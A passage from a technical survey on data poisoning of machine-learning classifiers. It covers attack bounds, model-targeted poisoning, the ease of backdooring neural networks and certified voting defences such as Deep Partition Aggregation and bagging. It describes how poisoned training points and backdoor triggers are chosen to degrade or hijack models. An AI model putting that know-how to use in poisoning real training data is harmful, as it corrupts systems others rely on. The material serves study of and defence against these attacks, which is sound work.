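The best poison lies at the two ends of this range, with label $+1$ at $-u$ and label $-1$ at $u$. When $w=+1$, every poisoned point that violates the margin pushes the boundary equally hard, wherever it lies, but a more extreme point adds more loss. The attack then has one of two effects. It may shift the boundary by some distance $s$, so that the risk becomes

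$$\tfrac12\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma_1-\gamma_2+2s}{2\sigma}\right)+\tfrac12\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma_1-\gamma_2-2s}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$. Or it may make the defender switch from $w=+1$ to $w=-1$, which reverses the predictions and raises the risk to $\Phi\big((\gamma_2-\gamma_1)/2\sigma\big)$.

If the means are symmetric around zero, the condition for a reversal is simple. Each poisoned point has loss $1+u$ under the original model and no loss under the reversed one. The defender therefore switches when $\epsilon(1+u)$ is at least the extra clean loss that the reversal causes. With $\sigma=1$ and $\epsilon=0.03$, the formulas give these values:

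| Distance between means | Clean error | Error after largest shift | $u$ needed for a reversal | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.87% | 15.93% | 53 | 84.1% |
| 4 | 2.28% | 2.36% | 96 | 97.7% |
| 6 | 0.13% | 0.32% | 132 | 99.9% |

The attack has almost no effect until the feasible range is wide enough, and then it ruins the classifier. The farther apart the classes are, the wider the range has to be.

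This sudden jump comes from restricting $w$ to two values. When Suya and colleagues let $w$ vary freely in simulations, the error rose gradually once $u$ was large enough, and it rose more for classes with a larger spread. Extreme poison makes the defender shrink $w$, which brings the clean scores closer together and makes the boundary easier to shift.

### Three measurements for real datasets

For datasets with many features, the exact optimum is unknown, but Suya and colleagues derive an upper bound. They let $\theta_c$ be the model learned from clean data, score every point with it, and measure three quantities along this one direction:

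- The projected constraint size, $\mathrm{Size}=\max_{\mathcal{F}}\langle\theta_c,x\rangle-\min_{\mathcal{F}}\langle\theta_c,x\rangle$, is the width of the feasible set.
- The projected separability, $\mathrm{Sep}$, is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- The projected standard deviation, $\mathrm{SD}$, is the spread of scores within a class. Its square is the average of the two class variances, weighted by the frequency of each class.

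The bound has the same form as $U(\theta_c)$ in the minimax calculation, but with a limit based on $\mathrm{Size}$ in place of the worst point's loss. For the hinge loss, leaving out the regularisation term, this gives

$$\mathrm{Risk}\ \le\ \mathbf{L}(\theta_c)+\epsilon\,(1+\mathrm{Size}),$$

as long as the clean decision boundary passes through the feasible set. A large $\mathrm{Sep}$ and a small $\mathrm{SD}$ keep the first term low, and a narrow feasible set keeps the second term low.

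Multiplying $\theta_c$ by a constant changes all three quantities without changing any prediction, so Suya and colleagues compare ratios:

| Dataset | Clean error | Rise at 3% poison | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
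| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without boundary emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The feasible set is about four times as wide as the gap between the classes on MNIST-1-7, and about a hundred times as wide on Enron. If the two classes have average scores of $+1$ and $-1$, the poison term in the bound is about 0.3 on MNIST-1-7 and about 6 on Enron. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the simple bound gives no information about Enron.

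The ratios match the damage well, but the match depends partly on which test examples are used to compute them. Suya and colleagues used only those that the clean model classifies correctly, because poison can cause new errors only on those. With all test examples included, Adult's first ratio drops from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15, although Adult is far harder to damage. The seven datasets also include three pairs of MNIST digits and two versions of Enron, so they provide fewer than seven independent cases.

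To test whether the feasible set causes vulnerability, they widened it artificially on MNIST-1-7 and left the clean data unchanged. The rise in error doubled from 2.4 to 4.9 points when pixel values were allowed up to 3 instead of 1, and reached 15.6 points with values up to 10. This is good evidence that width matters. The evidence for separability is weaker. Replacing images far from the boundary with copies of images near it increased the rise to 8.1 points, but it also changed both ratios.

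Class separation also matters for attacks on subgroups. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) finds that the difficulty of attacking a subgroup depends mainly on the dataset as a whole when the classes overlap, but varies much more between subgroups when the classes are well separated.

Suya and colleagues also tightened the bound by searching for the model that minimises it, instead of using $\theta_c$. At 3% poison with no filter, the new bound limits the error to about 20.1% on MNIST-1-7 and 34.9% on Dogfish, whereas the best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. Accuracy on MNIST-1-7 therefore cannot collapse at this budget if training and test loss stay close, but the bound does not rule out an attack several times stronger than any known one. The bound is less reliable on Dogfish, where training and test loss can differ widely.

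### What filters and better features change

The three measurements help to explain why the same filters work so unevenly. Suya and colleagues repeated the attacks on models protected by the L2 and slab filters:

| Dataset and poison | Rise without filters | Rise with filters | Sep/Size without | Sep/Size with | Sep/SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7, 10% | 7.7 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 6.25 |
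| Dogfish, 3% | 8.7 | 4.3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 5.14 |
| Enron, 3% | 31.9 | 25.6 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.18 |

Filters narrow the feasible set but do not move the classes apart. With filters, Dogfish and Enron have almost the same Sep/Size, yet the error rises six times as much on Enron, probably because its classes overlap more. Filtering also doubled the clean error on MNIST-1-7, from 1.2% to 2.4%.

Better features can improve separation. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features from neural networks of increasing quality. They limited each feature of the poison to its range in the clean data. Deeper networks and longer training improved both Sep/SD and Sep/Size and reduced the damage, and each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the rise in error. In a more realistic version, where the networks that supplied the features were trained without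 trucks or ships, the correlations were −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size. These figures come from a handful of networks, and the approach assumes that nobody has poisoned the network that supplies the features.

### How much poison does a chosen bad model need?

Instead of fixing the budget and asking how much damage is possible, one can fix a bad model and ask how much poison it takes to make the defender learn it. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, give both an attack and a lower bound. The attack repeats two steps:

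1. Train a model on the clean data and the poison so far.
2. Find the feasible point whose loss under this model exceeds its loss under the target model by the most, and add it to the poison.

For a convex loss with suitable regularisation, the learned model gets arbitrarily close to the target model as the attacker adds more poison, provided that some training data could produce the target.

The lower bound comes from comparing the target $\theta_p$ with any rival model $\theta$. The defender learns $\theta_p$ only if no rival has a lower total loss. The clean data favour the rival by $L(\theta;\mathcal{D}_c)$ subtracted from $L(\theta_p;\mathcal{D}_c)$, and the poison has to make up this difference. Ignoring regularisation, the number of poisoned points must be at least

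$$\frac{L(\theta_p;\mathcal{D}_c)-L(\theta;\mathcal{D}_c)}{\max_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)-\ell(\theta_p;x,y)\big]},$$

because the denominator is the most that a single point can contribute. Every rival gives a valid lower bound, so one can try all the intermediate models from the attack and keep the highest value.

| SVM and target error | Lower bound | Poison used by the attack | Lower bound as share of clean data |
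|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7, 5% | 874 | 1,737 | 6.7% |
| MNIST-1-7, 10% | 3,850 | 5,458 | 29.6% |
| Dogfish, 10% | 15 | 32 | 0.8% |
| Dogfish, 30% | 83 | 169 | 4.6% |

These numbers are consistent with the survey's finding that it takes far more poison to reach 10% error on MNIST-1-7 than on Dogfish. But each lower bound applies to only one model, and reaching another model with the same error may take much less poison. In the 2023 experiments, 10% poison (about 1,300 images) raised the error on MNIST-1-7 to 8.9%, and 54 images raised the test error on Dogfish to 31.8%. The lower bounds therefore do not show that an attacker needs 3,850 points on MNIST-1-7 or 83 on Dogfish to do comparable damage.

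Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, derive a threshold that needs no search over rivals. Let $g_c$ be the average gradient of the clean loss at the target $\theta$. Training can stop at $\theta$ only if the poison cancels this gradient, so in particular it must cancel the product $\langle\theta,g_c\rangle$. With the logistic loss, a poisoned point with $t=y\langle\theta,x\rangle$ contributes $-t/(1+e^t)$ to this product, which is never below about $-0.28$, however extreme the point. The target is therefore out of reach if

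$$\epsilon<\tau=\max\left(\frac{\langle\theta,g_c\rangle}{0.28},\,0\right).$$

For two-class linear models with unrestricted inputs, the converse also holds, so any budget above $\tau$ is enough. With the squared loss, common in models that predict numbers, there is no threshold because a single point's contribution has no limit. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) contains the related result that one poisoned example with unrestricted features can produce any chosen model.

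For the hinge loss, the limit on each contribution is $-1$ instead of $-0.28$. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with clean points at $x=2$ and $x=-2$, the bad model $\theta=-0.1$ has $\langle\theta,g_c\rangle=0.2$, so no attack can produce it with $\epsilon$ below 0.2, the same threshold as before. The model $\theta=-0.01$ makes exactly the same mistakes and needs only $\epsilon=0.02$, but the poison must then lie near $x=-100$ instead of $x=-10$. Like the lower bounds above, the threshold rules out one set of parameters but not the errors they cause. An attacker with a wide feasible set can cause the same errors by aiming for a scaled-down version of the bad model.

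### Neural networks

Lu and colleagues extended the threshold to neural networks, where it is necessary but may not be sufficient. They made bad target models by directly altering the parameters of trained ones, then searched for the poison with a refined version of the KKT attack. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and data | Target | $\tau$ | Attack at $\epsilon=0.03$ | Attack at $\epsilon=0.1$ | Attack at $\epsilon=\tau$ |
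|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.9 | 1.15 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 69.7 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 24.8 | 0.98 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | 1.29 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 20.0 |

At $\epsilon=\tau$, the attack nearly matched the target, as the theory predicts for linear models. But most of the damage occurred far below the threshold. With logistic regression, poison equal to a tenth of the clean data caused 90% of the target's loss of accuracy, although reaching the target would supposedly take more poison than clean data. These values of $\tau$ come from the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues found more predictive, but the threshold they prove for ten classes is about four times lower.

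The same experiments show the risk of inferring robustness from failed attacks. At 3% poison, an earlier attack had reduced the three models' accuracy by only 2.8, 1.1 and 5.5 points. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) reports the first poisoning attack that can make a neural network useless, though it does not always succeed. In both studies, a narrower feasible set weakened the attack. When Lu and colleagues limited their poison to the range of the clean data, the accuracy loss for logistic regression at $\epsilon=0.1$ fell from 63.8 to 26.8 points.

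Suya and colleagues applied their ratios to neural networks by treating the last layer as a linear classifier. For similar small networks, the ratios correctly marked CIFAR-10 as more vulnerable than MNIST. They failed when the architectures differed. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had better ratios than a small network on MNIST but lost more accuracy. The ratios may therefore help to compare datasets for one type of network, but not to choose between types.

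For attacks on a single test input, Xu and colleagues estimate the difficulty from a clean network, without running an attack. They find the smallest single gradient step that makes the network give the attacker's chosen answer, then calculate $\tau$ for the altered parameters. The step size and $\tau$ both helped to predict which wrong class would be easiest to induce. A simpler measure is how consistently a clean network classifies the input correctly during training. For some target classes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on inputs that the network had consistently classified correctly and 94% of the time on the others. None of these measures provides a guarantee, because an attacker may get the same answer through other parameters.

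Results for linear models can also understate the danger of backdoors. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses two Gaussian classes in which the attacker adds a trigger to a fraction $\pi$ of the examples in one class and changes their labels. When $\pi$ becomes small, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ for a linear model, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ for a model with one quadratic feature aligned with the trigger. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples must make the trigger ten times stronger against the linear model, but only about three times stronger against the quadratic one.

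The perfect alignment is an idealisation, but when Seddik and Seddik trained the feature by gradient descent, it reached 60% to 95% of the maximum alignment. At every poison fraction tested on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks that learned their own features could be backdoored with a weaker trigger than networks with frozen features. In the theoretical model, clean accuracy hardly changes at small $\pi$, so a dataset on which poison barely raises the overall error may still be easy to backdoor.

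## How does voting among separately trained models give a guarantee?

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), a defence that Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, gives a pointwise certificate for each test input, whereas a bound on average error gives little protection against backdoors and targeted attacks. Unlike the minimax bound, DPA doesn't need clean data or a convex loss, and it works with neural networks. DPA loses accuracy because each network learns from only a small part of the data.

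### One model for each part of the data

DPA needs a number of parts $k$ and a hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns any training example into a whole number.

1. Divide each example's hash value by $k$. The remainder determines which of the $k$ parts the example belongs to.
2. Train one model on each part, using nothing from the other parts.
3. For a test input, let every model predict a class and count the predictions as votes. The class with the most votes wins, and a tie goes to the class with the lower number.

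Inserting or deleting one training example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Let $v_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$, and let $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ equal 1 if a rival class $c'$ would win a tie against $c$, and 0 otherwise. The prediction cannot change as long as the attacker makes at most

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{v_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(v_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

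insertions and deletions in total. The brackets mean rounding down.

To prove this, suppose the attacker makes $r\le\rho$ changes, which affect at most $r$ parts. Every other part is unchanged, so it produces the same model and the same vote. The worst case for $c$ is that all $r$ affected models switch from $c$ to the same rival $c'$. Each switch takes one vote from $c$ and gives one to $c'$, so $c$'s lead is still at least $v_c-v_{c'}-2r$. By the definition of $\rho$, this is at least 0 if $c$ wins ties against $c'$, and at least 1 if it does not, so $c$ still wins.

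For example, suppose there are 250 models, of which 150 vote for "cat", 80 for "dog" and 20 for other classes. "Cat" leads by 70, and half of that is 35. After 35 changes the vote could be tied at 115 each, and "cat" wins the tie if it has the lower class number. If "dog" wins ties, the certificate covers only 34 changes, after which "cat" still leads 116 to 114.

The proof makes no assumptions about the data distribution or the form of the poison. It also applies whether the defender trains on clean or poisoned data. If a prediction made after training on poisoned data is certified against 35 changes, and the attacker made no more than 35, then training on the clean data would have given the same prediction. Unlike the minimax calculation, DPA can therefore certify a deployed model without access to the clean dataset.

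The certificate also applies to a test input with a backdoor trigger, but it guarantees only that poison has not changed the prediction for that input. The trigger can still cause a misclassification if it would also cause one in models trained on clean data.

### Keeping the parts separate

The proof fails if a change to one example can affect several parts. Suppose the defender sorted the training set and gave the first 1,000 examples to one model, the next 1,000 to another, and so on. Inserting one example at the front would push another example across every boundary and change every part. The hash value must therefore depend only on the example itself, not on its position or the other examples.

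For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as the hash. An attacker could choose which part an image goes into by adjusting a few pixels, but this does not weaken the certificate, which assumes that every poisoned example changes a different vote. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) suggests a hash that is harder to manipulate. It multiplies each pixel by a secret random weight, adds the results, and takes the remainder after division by a large prime. With two such sums per image, the probability that any two of 1.28 million images get the same hash is about $10^{-17}$. The defender can then sort images by hash value, which is faster than comparing them pixel by pixel.

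Training must also be deterministic. Neural networks usually start from random parameters and process their training examples in random order, so two training runs on the same part can produce models that vote differently. A model's vote could then change even if its part was unaffected, and the proof would no longer hold. Levine and Feizi sorted the examples within each part before training and fixed the random seed. They gave each part a different seed, which made the models' mistakes less alike and slightly improved the accuracy of the vote in most experiments.

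The guarantee can also fail in a subtler way if the models share statistics about the training data. The published code that Levine and Feizi adapted rescaled images with constants computed from the whole training set, even when it trained on a small subset. One poisoned image could influence every model through these constants, so Levine and Feizi computed them separately for each part of the training set.

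### More parts or better models

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the defence classifies correctly and certifies at a given budget. The last column below shows the largest number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test images |
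|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On MNIST, 509 changes are 0.85% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, nine changes are less than 0.02%, far below the 3% budgets of the earlier attack experiments. Handwritten digits are simple enough that a network can learn something useful from 20 of them, but it can't do the same with 20 photographs.

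The vote can be much more accurate than the individual models. With 3,000 parts, the average MNIST model is wrong about half the time, but the models' wrong answers are spread over nine classes, so the correct class usually still gets the most votes.

A larger $k$ gives each poisoned example a smaller share of the vote and raises the highest possible certificate, $k/2$. But it also leaves each model with fewer training examples, which reduces the lead of the correct class. The best $k$ therefore depends on how many changes the attacker can make. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, reran the CIFAR-10 experiments. Certified accuracy at 10 changes was similar, 46% with 50 parts and 44% with 250, but at 20 changes it was 19% with 50 parts and 34% with 250.

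The loss of accuracy is severe on harder tasks. Wang and Feizi applied DPA to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with the photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Accuracy fell from 52.5% with a single network to 35.9% with three parts and 18.3% with 16. Even 16 parts can certify at most eight changes. On an easier version of the task, where an answer counted as correct if the true class was among the top 100, accuracy fell less, from 97.0% to 83.2% with 16 parts.

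To choose $k$ with little computation, Wang and Feizi suggest training one model on a fraction $1/k$ of the data and checking whether its accuracy is acceptable. The vote is usually more accurate than this single model, but they found the improvement was limited in cases where DPA worked well.

DPA need not take longer to train than a single network. Wang and Feizi made each network narrower by a factor of $\sqrt k$, because the computation in most layers grows with the square of their width. Training 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single wide one. Prediction was still about six times slower at the largest batch size they tested.

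The certificate overstates the damage from real attacks because it is calculated as if one poisoned example could make a model give any answer. Wang and Feizi tested this with a backdoor whose trigger was a single black pixel. With 1,281 poisoned images, the attack succeeded on 67% of test images against a single network but on only 0.35% against a vote of 16 networks. They explain that many attacks become less effective when the training set and the number of poisoned images shrink by the same factor, as happens when the data is split among the models. Voting helped much less against a conspicuous 16-by-16-pixel trigger, reducing the success rate with 128 poisoned images only from 95% to 84%.

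### When the attacker can only flip labels

If attackers can change labels but not images, every model can safely learn from all the images as long as it uses only the labels in its own part. Levine and Feizi used this idea in a second defence, semi-supervised DPA (SS-DPA). For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a network first learns features from all the images without labels. The defender then trains a linear classifier for each part on these features.

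Since the attacker cannot change the images, the defender can sort them and divide them evenly into parts so that a label flip affects only one part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, the vote classified 89.0% of test images correctly, and half the test images had a certificate for at least 392 flips. An earlier method based on random label flips had reached 175.

In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi divided the MNIST-1-7 images into two clusters without looking at the labels, then used the labels only to decide which cluster contained the 1s. Each label is effectively one vote on that question, so an attacker has to flip nearly half of them to reverse the answer. The classifier was right 95.5% of the time, and every correct prediction was certified against up to 5,952 flips among the 13,007 labels. The certificate does not cover attackers who can add images, because new images could move the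 clusters.

### Random subsamples

Bagging, a standard method from the 1990s, also combines the votes of many models, but it trains each one on a random subsample of the data, so one example can appear in several subsamples. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) derived a certificate for this method too, in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*.

Suppose each model trains on $s$ examples drawn with replacement from a training set of size $N$. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that such a model predicts the most likely and second most likely classes for a test input. If the attacker replaces $r$ examples, a subsample avoids all of them with probability $(1-r/N)^s$. Only the remaining subsamples can produce different votes, and each changed vote can reduce the lead by 2. Apart from tiny rounding terms, the prediction is therefore safe if

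$$p_1-p_2>2\left(1-\Big(1-\frac rN\Big)^s\right).$$

With $N=60{,}000$, $s=100$ and a lead of 0.6, the guarantee covers up to 213 replaced examples. With $s=30$ and the same lead it covers up to 709, although models trained on 30 examples would probably have a smaller lead. Jia and colleagues also derived conditions for insertions, deletions and mixtures of all three. They proved that no larger guarantee can be derived from the limits on $p_1$ and $p_2$ alone, without assumptions about the learning algorithm.

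The exact probabilities are impractical to compute because there are $N^s$ possible subsamples. Jia and colleagues instead trained 1,000 models and used their votes to calculate a lower confidence limit for $p_1$ and an upper one for $p_2$. If the limits do not separate the two classes, the defence abstains. They chose the limits so that the probability of even one false certificate among 10,000 test images was at most 0.1%. This makes the limits cautious, so even if all 1,000 models agree, the lower limit for $p_1$ is only about 98.2%. The chance of a false certificate also grows as a system receives new inputs, whereas DPA's certificates have no failure probability.

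On MNIST, with $s=100$, bagging had a certified accuracy of 91.1% at 100 poisoned examples. The comparison with DPA depends on how we count the budget, because Jia and colleagues count a replacement as one change and Levine and Feizi count it as two. With 1,200 parts, DPA had a certified accuracy of 92.1% against 100 insertions and 86.5% against 100 replacements. The experiments also used different networks, so these differences are not due only to how the data was divided.

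On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report a clearer advantage for DPA against insertions. At 10 insertions, DPA certified more than 46% of test images, while bagging and a related random method certified less than 40%. At 20 insertions, DPA certified about 34% and the other two methods less than 25%.

When the poisoning budget is small, training models on separate parts of the data exposes at most slightly more of them to poison than training them on random subsamples. The certificate for separate parts assumes that no two poisoned examples fall into the same part, but random subsamples rarely contain two poisoned examples either. For 60,000 examples, 50 labels per model and 200 flipped labels, Levine and Feizi calculated that random subsampling would expose 15.4% of the models to poison, and separate parts would expose at most 16.7%.

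On MNIST-1-7, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95% at 50 poisoned examples, or 0.4% of the data. The minimax bound for the same dataset covers poisoning of up to 5%, but it is approximate and allows an error of up to 12%.

### Using each example several times

DPA assumes that every poisoned example takes a vote from the winning class, because the attacker could target only the models that voted for that class, even if many others may not have. Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation makes such targeting harder by training several models on each example.

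1. Split the training set into $kd$ small parts with a hash function.
2. Send each small part to $d$ of the $kd$ models, following a fixed pattern that gives every model $d$ small parts.
3. Train all the models and take a majority vote.

As in DPA, each model trains on about $1/k$ of the data, and each example affects a fraction $1/k$ of the votes. But each example now affects a fixed group of $d$ models, which may not all have voted for the winner.

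Suppose DPA has six models, of which three vote for "cat" and one each for "dog", "deer" and "bird". One poisoned example can change a "cat" vote to "dog", leaving the two classes tied at two votes each. With $d=2$, Finite Aggregation has 12 models, and the same proportions give 6, 2, 2 and 2 votes. If no small part feeds two models that both vote for "cat", one poisoned example can remove at most one "cat" vote and add up to two "dog" votes, so "cat" still wins 5 to 4 in the worst case.

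In general, let $a_j$ be the share of votes for the winning class $c$ among the $d$ models that use small part $j$, and let $b_j$ be the share for a rival. One poisoned example in part $j$ can reduce the lead, measured as a share of all votes, by at most

$$\frac{1+a_j-b_j}{k}.$$

In DPA, the corresponding limit is always $2/k$. To certify $r$ changes, Wang and colleagues add up the $r$ largest values of this expression and check that the lead is at least as large as the sum, with a correction for ties. They repeat the check for every rival class.

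| Dataset | Parts in DPA | Changes | Certified accuracy with DPA | With Finite Aggregation, $d=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 300 | 77.12% | 80.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 46.44% | 50.31% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 15 | 30.19% | 34.96% |

These are the largest gains on each dataset, at 3.05, 3.87 and 4.77 percentage points. Clean accuracy stayed about the same, but the defender has to train 32 times as many models (38,400 for MNIST). As $d$ grows, the method approaches a vote over random subsets that each include any given example with probability $1/k$, so Finite Aggregation falls between DPA and random methods such as bagging.

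Run-off election, which Rezaei and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes how the defender counts the votes. Wang and Feizi describe it as a two-stage voting scheme that increases the certified bounds of both DPA and Finite Aggregation. In the second round, all the models choose between the two leading classes, so a model that first voted for another class can still affect the result. In the earlier example with 250 models, suppose that 15 of the 20 models that voted for other classes prefer "cat" to "dog". "Cat" would win the second round by 165 to 85, and an attacker would need to change 40 votes instead of 35 to cancel the lead. A valid certificate also has to rule out attacks that bring a different class into the second round.

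All these percentages are calculated as if the attacker could use the whole budget separately against each test image. Collective certificates, including those for a variant called hash bagging, account for the attacker having to use the same poisoned training set against all the images.

### How much poison can any defence tolerate?

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) argue in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that the certificates on CIFAR-10 are small because the task itself is easy to poison, rather than because voting is a weak defence. They conjecture that if a task takes at least $n$ clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of size $N$.

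The conjecture concerns one test input $x_0$ with most likely label $y_0$. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learning algorithm predicts $y_0$ with at least a fixed probability $\tau$. According to the conjecture, for every learning algorithm and every training set size $N$, an attacker who knows the data distribution can make the algorithm no more likely to predict $y_0$ than a random guess by inserting and deleting at most a constant times $N/n$ examples on average. The intuition is that if $N/n$ of the training examples are poisoned, a random sample of $n$ examples contains about one of them.

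The definition has to exclude algorithms that ignore the data. An algorithm that always answers "cat" needs no examples to classify a cat correctly, and poisoning can't change its answer. In two of the tasks below, Wang and colleagues therefore consider only algorithms whose predictions swap when the corresponding training labels are swapped. In the third, the algorithm must do better than chance whatever the true class centres are.

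They proved the conjecture for three tasks:

| Task | Clean examples needed | Share of poison that defeats any defence |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ inputs and $k$ classes, matched one to one | at least order $k$ | order $1/k$ |
| $m$ inputs with unrelated labels | at least order $m$ | order $1/m$ |
| $k$ Gaussian classes with equal spread in all directions | at least order $k/\Delta$ | order $\Delta/k$ |

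For Gaussian classes, $\Delta$ lies between 0 and 1 and is small when the test input is almost equally far from the two nearest class centres. Such an input is hard to learn and easy to attack.

The task with unrelated labels is the simplest example of why the two quantities are linked. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs, all equally common, and the label of one reveals nothing about the others. To learn the label of $x_0$, an algorithm needs an example of $x_0$, which takes about 1,000 draws on average. A training set of 50,000 examples contains about 50 copies of $x_0$, so an attacker who relabels those copies controls everything the algorithm can learn about that label.

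Wang and colleagues also give a more general argument. Suppose two data distributions imply different labels for $x_0$ and have total variation distance $\delta$, meaning the probability of any event differs by at most $\delta$ between them. An algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ clean examples to tell them apart. An attacker can make a training set from one distribution look exactly like one from the other by changing about $\delta N$ examples on average. If $\delta$ is 0.01, learning takes at least on the order of 100 examples and the attack changes about 1% of the data. This supports the conjecture but does not prove it for every task.

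If the conjecture is true, DPA is close to the best possible defence. With $n$ examples per part there are $N/n$ parts, so a lead of a fraction $\Lambda$ of the votes certifies about

$$\frac{\Lambda}{2}\cdot\frac Nn$$

changes. This matches the conjectured limit up to a constant factor, provided that the models in the vote use the most data-efficient algorithm. Finite Aggregation has the same property. A constant factor can still matter a great deal in practice, but larger improvements would have to come from algorithms that learn from fewer examples.

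For example, with 50,000 training images, 1,000 images per part and a lead of 40%, the certificate covers about 10 changes. If a better algorithm achieves the same lead with 500 images per part, the defender can use twice as many parts and certify about 20 changes.

Wang and colleagues tested this idea with stronger data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the models then needed half as much data to reach the same accuracy, and the certified number of changes roughly doubled. On GTSRB, they needed a quarter to a third as much, and the certified number more than tripled. An augmentation recipe from ImageNet worked about as well on CIFAR-10 as the recipe designed for CIFAR-10, so the gain does not depend on tuning the recipe to the data under attack.

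A possible counterexample was a defence based on nearest neighbours, which tolerated far more poison than DPA on CIFAR-10 when low clean accuracy was acceptable. It compared images using hand-designed features that describe the directions of edges. When Wang and colleagues gave DPA a nearest-neighbour classifier with the same features, DPA's certificates became about as strong as those of the other defence. The advantage apparently came from the more data-efficient features rather than a better way of resisting poison.

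### Data with few labels

Partitioning works badly when labels are scarce, as they often are in graphs. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations, and a common task is to classify all the nodes when only some have labels. An attacker may flip labels or add and delete edges. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended DPA to this setting in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, assuming that the attacker cannot change the nodes' features. They assign each label to a part by hashing the node's features, and each edge by hashing the features of the two nodes it joins.

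The certificate remains valid, but the models have too little data to learn from. On Cora-ML, a citation graph with seven classes, using 281 parts leaves each model with an average of four labels, even when 40% of the nodes are available for training. With 80 parts, accuracy was close to 40%, compared with about 79% for one network trained on all the labels.

Dividing the edges causes a similar problem. With more than 50 parts, hardly any nodes in a part are still connected. A network that ignores edges is immune to attacks on them, so a certificate against such attacks is useful only if the accuracy it guarantees is higher than that network's accuracy. On Cora-ML, plain partitioning was less accurate than this baseline even without an attack.

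Gosch and colleagues repair both problems by generating extra training data within each part:

- **Labels.** They first spread the known labels along the edges to neighbouring nodes and keep the most confident results as pseudo-labels. They then train a network, add its most confident predictions as further pseudo-labels, and train the final model. Starting with the network worked less well, because it had only about ten labels to learn from.
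- **Edges.** They train a network on the few edges in the part, then add pseudo-edges between nodes that it confidently assigns to the same class. A second network trains on the enlarged set of edges.

Each part generates its own extra data, so one flipped label or changed edge still affects only one vote and the certificate holds. This method typically raised accuracy to between 70% and 80% and made the certificates against label flips, edge changes and combinations of the two much stronger. In tests with three kinds of network, accuracy without poisoning was about 80% when the method guarded against label flips, 76% for edge changes and 67% for both.

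The repair depends on neighbouring nodes usually belonging to the same class, and other graphs would need different techniques. Generating edges takes too much computation for large graphs, although the label method scales to them. On Cora-ML, with 30% of the nodes available for training, using more than about 100 parts would leave some models with no labels, which limits the certificate to about 50 flips.

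*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends partition voting to text by certifying how many training examples an attacker must change to alter a model's output or make it produce a particular harmful phrase.

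## How does a guarantee for single predictions become a bound on total error?

Voting defences certify one prediction at a time, but an indiscriminate attacker wants as many mistakes as possible. To bound the total, suppose a defence classifies a test input correctly and holds a pointwise certificate for it at budget $r$. No attack within that budget can make the defence wrong on that input. Only the other inputs can go wrong, so under every such attack

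$$\text{test error}\ \le\ 1-\text{certified accuracy at budget } r.$$

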